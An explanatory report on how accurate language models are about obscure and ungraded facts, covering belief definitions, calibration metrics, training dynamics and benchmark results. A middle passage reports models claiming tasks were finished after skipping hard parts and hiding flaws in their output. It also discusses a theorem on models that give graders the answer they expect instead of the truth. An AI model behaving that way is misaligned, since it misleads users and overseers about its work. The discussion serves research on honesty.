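# Accuracy of language-model beliefs on rarely queried facts and low-stakes questions

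## What are language-model beliefs, and which of them does training grade?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from what came before. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and picks up an enormous number of facts in the process. A model is almost always right when asked for the capital of a country, but when asked about something obscure, it often gives a wrong answer that is just as fluent.

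*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of hallucination, which is a plausible falsehood presented as fact. In November 2025, the researchers asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three abstained by declining to give a specific answer.

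If a model gets an acronym wrong, the mistake does little harm, and probably no developer ever checked that answer. Developers correct a model by scoring some of its answers and training it to give more answers like those that scored well. They can score answers to only a tiny share of the questions people might ask. Does this training also improve all the unscored answers, including those about obscure facts and low-stakes matters?

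### What counts as a belief

A language model believes an answer, as this report uses the term, if it gives the same answer however the question is phrased and relies on that answer when it reasons about something else. This definition is enough for questions of accuracy and makes no claim about the model's inner life.

Many wrong answers fail this test. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. It would be odd to call this a false belief, since the model has no settled answer, only a tendency to give some date when asked for one. Researchers call this confabulation, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats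 incompatible answers across repeated samples as the sign of it.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies models that answer a question correctly but then get an equivalent paraphrase wrong. Such a model may well have stored the fact but fail to recall it consistently. One correct answer on a test is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it seems.

The other half of the definition, reliance in further reasoning, is harder to check. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested it by planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if a falsehood were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's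 maintenance budget. The model used most of the planted facts in its work and kept to them when challenged. Falsehoods that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text containing it. That model met the reliance half of the definition but not the other half, so whether it believed the claim has no clear yes-or-no answer.

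Two philosophers had already argued that the answer should come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, looked inside the model, at the patterns of activity that a sentence sets off, and asked what such a pattern must do to count as belief-like. They gave four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the pattern should track the truth on matters where the model has had every chance to learn it.
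2. Coherence: the pattern should respect logic and ignore wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern should work across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers.
4. Use: the model should draw on the pattern when it produces text. If a researcher pushes the pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to give worse advice about going out in the rain.

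None of these is enough alone. Other researchers had built a probe, a small separate program that uses the model's internal activity to classify statements as true or false, and it did very well on simple statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

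The working definition above takes coherence and use from this list. It leaves out accuracy because the question is how accurate the beliefs are. A model that consistently gives the wrong founding year for a village, and reasons from it, has a false belief about the village. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this, since they require accuracy only on settled and familiar claims. The definition also leaves out uniformity, to avoid assuming that a model treats obscure subjects as it treats famous ones.

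How stable is stable enough? Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, proposed a number. Take a claim P that the model believes, and every other claim x in the test set that the model does not reject. The stability of P is the share of those x for which P stays above the model's threshold for belief, given x:

γ(P) = (number of x with Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of x)

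Across 12 open models, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for what medicines treat. The strength of a model's belief in a claim, taken alone, predicted less than half of the variation in stability, so one of two equally strong beliefs can change much more easily than the other. Under repeated challenges in conversation, less stable beliefs changed more than equally strong but more stable ones in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. The probabilities come from a probe, so the probe itself may produce some of this pattern.

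### The answer, the stated confidence and the information inside

A model's answer can disagree with the confidence it states, as in "I am 80% sure", and both can disagree with the information held in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts).

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the first with the third. They gave three small open models without search about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Then they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. By that measure, the internal states held on average 40% more knowledge than the models' own output probabilities showed, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57%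 for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. In these cases the model fails to output a fact it has encoded, so training it on more facts would be the wrong fix.

These are small models of an earlier generation, and the size of the gap in current systems is unknown. A classifier of this sort also has a problem in principle, because it learns from labelled examples and the labels bring in information from outside the model (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*).

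Yamin and colleagues studied only models' behaviour, which is usually all that outsiders can observe in closed commercial models. They gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a diagnosis. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to choose an action. If the stated probability captured all the relevant information the model had, also knowing the action should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the models acted on information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which is mildly reassuring about stated confidence, at least in stylized clinical tasks. The result also partly answers Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model.

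### What the two stages of training reach

The first stage is pretraining. The model gets a passage and predicts each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next:

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the passage is an obituary that gives the person's birthday (day and month), and treat that date as a single token. A model that hasn't learned the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of about 5.9 on that token (the natural logarithm of 365). A model that puts 90% on the right date has a loss of about 0.1. After each batch of text, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more probable.

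The formula does not weight tokens by importance. The date in the obituary, a safety limit in an engineering manual and a comma each add one term to the sum. Importance affects training only through the choice and quantity of text. A fact repeated in a thousand documents nudges the weights a thousand times, while a fact from a single obituary nudges them once, or a few times if the developer goes through the data more than once. The loss also favours whatever token came next in the document, whether the resulting statement is true or false.

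Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, exists only for prompts that somebody chose and answers that the model sampled, so a false belief that never shows up in a sampled answer does not lower the reward.

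An ungraded question is one whose answer never affected any reward. Pretraining still shaped the answer through every document relevant to the subject, and rewards for other answers may have shaped it indirectly, because the same weights produce all the answers.

Benchmarks also grade beliefs, though less directly. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 article that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A test question can therefore help decide which model the public gets, even if no answer to it ever earned a reward.

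### Rare, rarely asked, low-stakes, ungraded

Four properties of a question are easy to confuse. Whether the fact is rare depends on the training text, and whether people seldom ask about it depends on the users. A question is low-stakes if a wrong answer would do the asker little harm, which varies with who is asking and why. For example, Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up elevator capacity limit. Whether a question is ungraded depends on which prompts the developer chooses.

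| Question | In the training text | How often people ask | Cost of an error | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Very common | Often | Low | Very likely |
| Which day comes after Tuesday? | Very common | Seldom | Low | Perhaps not |
| What is the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller? | Common | Often | High | Very likely |
| Do these two seldom-used drugs interact dangerously? | Rare | Seldom | High | Probably not |
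| In which years was Santa Anna vice president? (benchmark trivia) | Fairly rare | Seldom | Low | Heavily, at least through model selection |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Rare | Seldom | Low | Probably not |

Most of the last column is guesswork, because developers seldom publish the prompts they reward. The exception is the trivia question, which comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Developers often prominently report their models' scores on it.

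The drug interaction and Santa Anna rows cause most of the confusion. The drug interaction row matches the PGGB row except that an error could put someone in hospital. A developer who cares about such errors can reward correct answers on some pairs of drugs, but can hardly cover every pair. The Santa Anna question has very low stakes, but it counts toward the SimpleQA score, which laboratories watch. A good SimpleQA result is therefore evidence about the kind of rare facts that developers measure. Applying it to rare facts that nobody measures requires a further argument.

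### Calibration

No model will get every row of that table right, so it matters whether its confidence falls when it has little information. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain.

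Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and 60 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error extends this to a whole test. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

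Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If those 100 answers are the whole test, the error is 0.20. Adding 300 answers at 50% confidence, of which 150 are right, lowers the error to (100 ÷ 400) × 0.20 = 0.05, although the model is still just as overconfident on the original 100.

A low expected calibration error can hide major flaws in a model's confidence. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Averaging over common and rare facts can also hide poor calibration on the rare ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 about common facts and 20 about rare ones. If it gets 75 of the common ones and 5 of the rare ones right, its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but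 its accuracy on the rare facts is only 25%.

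## Why might training correct answers it never grades, and why might it not?

Rewarding some answers changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions nobody graded. There are serious arguments for expecting those other answers to improve, get worse or stay the same.

### Local pressure

Suppose a developer rewards correct answers about chemistry, while the model holds a false belief about the age of a village church. A version of the model with a correct belief about the church would get the same score, so the reward gives training no reason to correct the false one. That belief stays about as accurate as it was after pretraining, however long the chemistry training continues.

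Choosing between finished models, as developers do with benchmark scores, has the same limit. People seldom notice a mistake about a village church, so neither kind of selection is likely to correct it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* discusses both kinds and refers to the behavioral selection model, an account of how to predict an AI's motivations.

The post comes from an AI safety organisation and mostly describes its author's work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and reported that they had finished. These problems were worst on difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check, and the models hardly seemed to try on conceptual writing. In one case, the author asked for questions that each took several steps of reasoning to answer. The model wrote questions that gave away one of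 the steps, and presented a neat sample without mentioning the flaw. When the author asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once.

The author acknowledges that this is one person's experience with unusually long and hard tasks. It is also weaker support for local pressure than it looks. The author suspects that training did grade hard-to-check work, but graded it badly and so rewarded work that merely looked successful, whereas an ungraded question never had a grade. The author also believes that the bad habits carried over from training to everyday use, which is the opposite of staying local. The contrast between tasks does fit local pressure, since the models did better work where checking was easy. The author gave a chance of about 70% that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought similar behaviour very likely to persist where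 even experts often disagree.

### Spreading accuracy

A model can't store a separate answer to every possible question, so it has to work out many answers. Some philosophers argue that an ability to track the truth can therefore develop even in a system trained only to predict text. For example, a document might give the year a ship was launched and, a page later, its age when it sank. A model that has the launch year right and can subtract will predict the age better than one that has only learned how such sentences usually sound. The same ability would help with ships that no grader asks about. These philosophers add that whether training produces this ability is an empirical question, because some settings put little pressure on accuracy.

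Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much bolder claim, in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* on their site If Anyone Builds It, that a false belief instilled in an AI becomes more fragile the more the AI's beliefs come from general mechanisms rather than memorization. To make a smart AI believe that the Earth is flat, they argue, a developer would have to hide far more than photographs from space, because the Earth's shape also shows in the way ships disappear over the horizon and in the shadows that Eratosthenes used to calculate its circumference. They add that a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it.

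Yudkowsky and Soares make a good argument about the shape of the Earth, a fact with traces almost everywhere, and they are writing about AI systems much more capable than today's. Their argument gives little reason to expect progress on facts with hardly any traces, such as birthdays. If a model has never come across Adam Kalai's birthday, it can't work out the date from anything else it has learned. Among the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted, those that contradicted basic science held up less well than the rest, which fits this distinction.

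A weaker version of the expectation does cover isolated facts. Graded questions give a model practice in recalling what it has encoded and in recognizing when it has nothing to recall, and ungraded questions require the same two skills. Better recall would raise accuracy on rare facts that the model has encoded but often fails to produce. Recognizing gaps more reliably would replace some wrong answers with abstentions and improve calibration, though it would not add right answers.

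### Spreading guesswork

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares models to pupils taking an exam. At school, he guessed when he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question. He could also have written "John Smith" whenever he didn't know a name in American history, since about one American in 10,000 has that name and a wrong answer scored no worse than a blank. Embarrassment stops most pupils from doing this, but not models. Alexander argues that training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, so models learn to guess every time and keep guessing when people use them. Companies reduce this habit in post-training.

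He is only partly right about pretraining, because its loss does penalise overconfident guesses. In the obituary example, spreading probability evenly over 365 days gave a loss of 5.9. Suppose the model instead puts 50% on 3 July and spreads the rest evenly. Its loss is 0.7 if the birthday is 3 July and 6.6 if it isn't, for an average of about 6.6. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread. But a model that writes an answer has to pick something, and even one with perfectly calibrated probabilities will name a day, because the words "was born on" almost always precede a date and hardly ever an admission of ignorance.

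Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. This habit also seems more likely than any particular fact to carry over to ungraded questions, because the boiling point of ethanol is useful for very few questions, while a tendency to answer regardless affects every question.

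Alexander says that when researchers look inside a model during a hallucination, they find activity related to deception. He takes this to mean the model has information that its guess is probably wrong. If so, better training could bring that information into the answer. But readings of a model's internal activity need the same caution as the truth probe that Herrmann and Levinstein tested. The Redwood Research post describes a similar habit in longer work, where models almost never volunteered that they might have done part of a task badly.

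### How an update reaches an untrained question

In reinforcement learning, an update makes a sampled answer y to a prompt x more or less likely. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the log-probability rises as that weight increases. The update moves the weights along this list:

Δθ = η · A · ∇log p(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A is the advantage, typically the reward for y minus the average reward for the model's answers to the same prompt. Now take an answer y′ to a prompt x′ that training never used. For a small step, its log-probability changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights:

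Δlog p(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log p(y′ | x′), ∇log p(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the advantage is 1. The rewarded answer has the gradient (2, 1). If an untrained answer has the gradient (1, 3), the inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so its log-probability rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and it becomes about 5% more likely. An untrained answer with the gradient (1, −2) has an inner product of zero and doesn't change. One with the gradient (−1, −1) has an inner product of −3 and becomes about 3% less likely.

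The three expectations imply different things about this number. If pressure is local, the number is close to zero for most ungraded questions. If accuracy spreads, the number tends to be positive for correct answers. If guesswork spreads, the number is positive for confident wrong answers, which then replace "I don't know".

The formula describes one small step. Gradients change over a long training run, and the optimizers developers use in practice rescale the step for each weight, so developers can't predict the result of the whole run by simply scaling up the first step. The model also learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong and gets no reward, because each answer then has an advantage of zero.

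### Answers borrowed from other questions

Ren and Sutherland (2024) developed this kind of analysis for language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), divides the influence of one example on another into the similarity between them, the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, and a correction for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. It also extends the analysis from fine-tuning on given answers to a form of reinforcement learning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study over-refusal, in which models decline harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It considers only the first token of each response because whole answers are much harder to analyse.

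Ren and Sutherland also proposed an explanation for hallucinations in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Suppose the training data correctly name the engineer who built one lighthouse. A question about another lighthouse farther up the coast is worded much the same and probably has a similar gradient, so training makes the engineer's name a more likely answer there too, even if someone else built that one. They call this explanation hypothetical. If it is correct, checking that all the training answers are true doesn't prevent these hallucinations.

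Penalizing bad answers also has side effects. Ren and Sutherland studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When this training runs too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely, which they attribute to what they call the squeezing effect. A developer who penalizes wrong answers therefore can't assume that the probability taken from them goes to the right ones.

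### Helpful and harmful overlap

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned small open models on given answers instead of rewarding sampled ones. The formula is the same as for rewarding sampled answers, with the advantage fixed at 1.

Training can improve answers it never grades. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably. The model then correctly answered 95.8% of questions about other facts it had learned in pretraining but hadn't met in fine-tuning. A related experiment shows the improvement more directly. When the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions rose from 82.0% to a peak of 86.9% during training.

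The capital of a country and the language of a book are unrelated facts, but a model needs some of the same weights to read both questions and produce a short answer, so the two gradients overlap in those weights. In another run, Kaplan and colleagues mixed in 8,000 facts that the model didn't have and updated only its attention layers, which move information between words. The model learned 1% of the new facts but still answered 93.1% of the held-out questions correctly. The skill of answering can evidently spread even when the model learns almost no new facts. This doesn't show that the model's beliefs became more accurate, since it already had the held-out facts.

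For the harmful case, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries, such as Bergadena (a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena) to Greece. Because the model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan there. To a first approximation, the effect on Milan is the product of the learning rate, a term for the answer, and the overlap between the two cities' representations.

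To test this, the team taught the model 10,000 such facts under each of four naming schemes. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
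|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mixture of real names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mixture of real names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Mixture of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million invented facts lowered the model's accuracy by 39 points when the facts used city-like names, but by at most 4 when they used random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues explain that accuracy falls further as facts are added because small pushes accumulate. The invented places belong to different countries, so the pushes partly cancel, but their typical total still grows with the square root of their number. The model gets Milan's country wrong once another country's total push exceeds Italy's original lead. The researchers claim only that this account predicts which conditions do more damage, not how much.

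Answers that are only slightly more probable than the next alternative should change first, and answers about rare facts are probably among them. This extrapolates from Kaplan and colleagues, who tested only facts that the model had previously answered reliably.

Their finding that random identifiers did less damage than city-like names also limits how much of the damage guessing can explain. If fine-tuning had simply taught the model to answer whether or not it had the information, both should have done equal damage. But the study counted only questions that the model used to get right, so it doesn't show whether the model also began to guess more on questions it could never answer. Penalizing the model for drifting from its own earlier output probabilities can prevent most of the damage. In an experiment with ordinary facts, this penalty reduced the loss from new learning on held-out questions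 from about 15 points to about 2.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) suggests how a habit of guessing could spread to questions that training never grades. In its experiments, models fine-tuned on little-known facts were less accurate than models fine-tuned on well-known ones, even though pretraining had included both. The researchers also proved, in a theoretical setting, that training on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer. Asked where an obscure composer was born, such a model would name a typical birthplace for composers, even if it had stored the right one.

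### When truth and the grader's opinion earn the same reward

Reward may also teach a model to give the answer the grader expects, which is not always the true one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a developer checks a model's answers about history against an encyclopedia, and every entry used in training is correct. An honest model gives the answer it considers most likely to be true. Another model, which they call an evaluation simulator, gives the answer it expects the grader to accept. Both get full marks in training, and they differ only where the encyclopedia is wrong.

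The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on whether the model's answer matches the grader's best guess.
- The grader makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in at least one other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it may produce any agent that performs optimally in every training situation.

In training, the grader's opinion and the truth always coincide, so the simulator, which aims at the grader's opinion, performs optimally. A training method that is indifferent among optimal agents may therefore produce the simulator instead of an honest model. No method that meets these assumptions can guarantee honesty by feedback on behaviour alone, even when the feedback is perfect. If the grader makes mistakes in training, and the model can learn to predict them, a second theorem shows that every robustly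 capable agent is a simulator, because honesty then receives less reward.

When feedback is perfect, the theorem rules out a guarantee that training will correct ungraded answers, but it does not establish whether the risk of failure is one in two or one in a billion. The assumption that training favours neither honest nor grader-pleasing answers may not hold, because real training starts from a pretrained network and moves in small steps, and the overlaps between gradients may favour one or the other. The theorem does not cover methods that inspect the model's internals as well as its answers.

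The theorem is also about honesty rather than accuracy. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its best guess is true. A simulator of that kind would have the right answer but give a different one. A model asked an obscure question usually lacks the information, though, so even its honest best guess is likely to be wrong.

### Cheap mistakes in people

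People also seem to make more mistakes when being wrong has little effect on them. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality: people enjoy some false beliefs, especially about politics, and indulge them when the errors do them little personal harm. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, discusses a related theory on which some professed beliefs signal loyalty and stop guiding behaviour when it matters to be right. He prefers more ordinary explanations. People take many beliefs from experts without learning what follows from them, and sometimes they don't believe what they report. Caplan's explanation doesn't work for models because it requires that whoever makes the error can be harmed by it. A person has a reason to think harder when the stakes rise, but a model loses nothing when a user acts on its wrong answer. The stakes can affect the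 model only if they affected a reward in training, or if the model learned from human text that people take more care when a lot is at stake. Levy's point about beliefs taken from others applies better to models. A fact that appeared in only one training document may have few connections to anything else the model learned, and so may play little part in its reasoning.

### What each expectation predicts

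All three expectations can be partly right, because one update changes several things. Learning new facts might affect only questions about those facts, while improved recall spreads to other questions, as does a greater tendency to answer when the model has nothing to recall. Each prediction below is for one expectation taken alone.

| Expectation | Accuracy on held-out facts | Calibration | Response to stakes | Persistence of errors |
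|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pressure | Reward leaves it about where pretraining put it | Improves only on the kinds of question where confidence affected reward | More care only in situations like those where training rewarded care | Errors last as long as no graded answer depends on them |
| Spreading accuracy | Rises for facts that the model has encoded or can infer, but not for isolated facts it never learned | Improves on ungraded questions too | Low-stakes answers are about as accurate as high-stakes ones of equal difficulty | Errors that conflict with many other facts go first, and isolated ones last longest |
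| Spreading guesswork | Hardly rises, while wrong answers replace abstentions | Worsens, with confidence above accuracy | The model guesses even when a mistake would be costly | Errors continue across subjects until training makes a wrong answer cost more than an abstention |

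## How often are current models wrong about obscure facts?

All three expectations concern mistakes about facts that people rarely ask for. Estimates of how common these mistakes are depend heavily on how the questions were chosen. On one current test of specialist facts, leading models working from memory answer between about 2% and 22% of the questions wrongly. They fail to give the right answer on roughly a third to a half of the questions, because some of them often abstain. OpenAI found that around 1% of its models' factual claims were wrong in responses to prompts that resemble everyday use of ChatGPT.

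### Four ways to count mistakes

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of specialist knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In one sample question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model can't search or consult documents, and it is told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades the answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give examples of each grade in *AA-Omniscience*: "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as abstaining.

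Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, and N the total. Then:

- accuracy = c ÷ N
- error rate = i ÷ N
- abstention rate = a ÷ N
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The leaderboard for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the original paper does, as incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. A rate of 69% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 69% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false.

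A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and abstains once. Its error rate is 9%, but its hallucination rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. Another model that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 60 has a hallucination rate of only 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, although it gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

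Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, 100 × (c − i) ÷ N, which runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, and only three of the 36 models in the original paper did better. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third, as well as the error rate. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ (100 − 68), or about 69%. The table gives the same calculation for three other models, with rounded figures.

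| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but only about a fifth as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, gives fewer of both than Carbon. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is the lowest on the leaderboard, but its net score isn't in the top three. Together, these results imply that its accuracy is at most about 48% and its error rate is between 2% and 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 has the second-highest net score, 48, and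 none of its settings has an accuracy above 66%, so it answers at most about 18% of questions incorrectly.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a major achievement. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It evidently declines nearly every question it can't answer.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows the same trade-off on another test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces results from the model's system card (the safety and testing report a developer publishes with a model), Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual test of facts incorrectly and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. The error rate is low, but the model answered at most about a third of the questions correctly.

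### Hard questions by selection

Jackson and colleagues used a program to write questions intended to be answerable only by experts. The program drew on authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and the questions covered 42 topics in fields including law, health, business and engineering. The researchers then tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

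This kind of filter greatly raises the error rate. Suppose a model can answer 9,000 of 10,000 candidate questions, an error rate of 10%. The test's designers drop 7,000 questions that every model gets right. The same model gets 2,000 of the remaining 3,000 right, an error rate of 33%. The 22% for Fable 5.1 is therefore not an estimate of how often it errs on specialist questions in general. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, partly because the company removed those that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

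Every fact in AA-Omniscience appeared in a publication that professionals rely on. A model might well do worse on facts of no economic interest, such as the founding date of a village church, but the benchmark can't show whether it does.

Accuracy on the original 6,000 questions rose quickly. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Gemini 3 Pro then beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points and had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the arithmetic above, it still answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy in Artificial Analysis's table, and in September Fable 5.1 reached 67%. Wrong answers fell more slowly. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the best net score in the original paper, answered 31% of the questions wrongly.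 In September 2026, OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had the best net score, 44. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it answered no more than about 21% wrongly.

SimpleQA is an older set of 4,326 short questions, including the one about Santa Anna. OpenAI released it in late 2024 as a harder test than those then in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions, partly because the original overrepresented certain topics and question formats. At the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both sets, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include SimpleQA.

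*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test (one without search or documents) drawn from questions many users care about. The test keeps only questions that were hard for models and whose answers Wikipedia supports. It is therefore useful for measuring accuracy on popular but difficult questions, and much less useful for questions that hardly anyone asks.

### Facts from pages that developers throw away

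Developers usually filter web pages for quality before pretraining. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for rare facts among the pages that such a filter rejects. They used a model to look for pairs of pages that contradict each other about a fact, and generated 8,254 candidate questions from 4,127 contradictions. A program then searched the web for authoritative sources supporting both answers, and human reviewers checked the results. The 1,094 remaining questions make up ElephantBench.

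In one example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. A model gets full marks only if it gives both dates from memory. Giving just one counts as partial recall, and giving neither, or adding a wrong answer, counts as failure.

| Model | Both answers | One answer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
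| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

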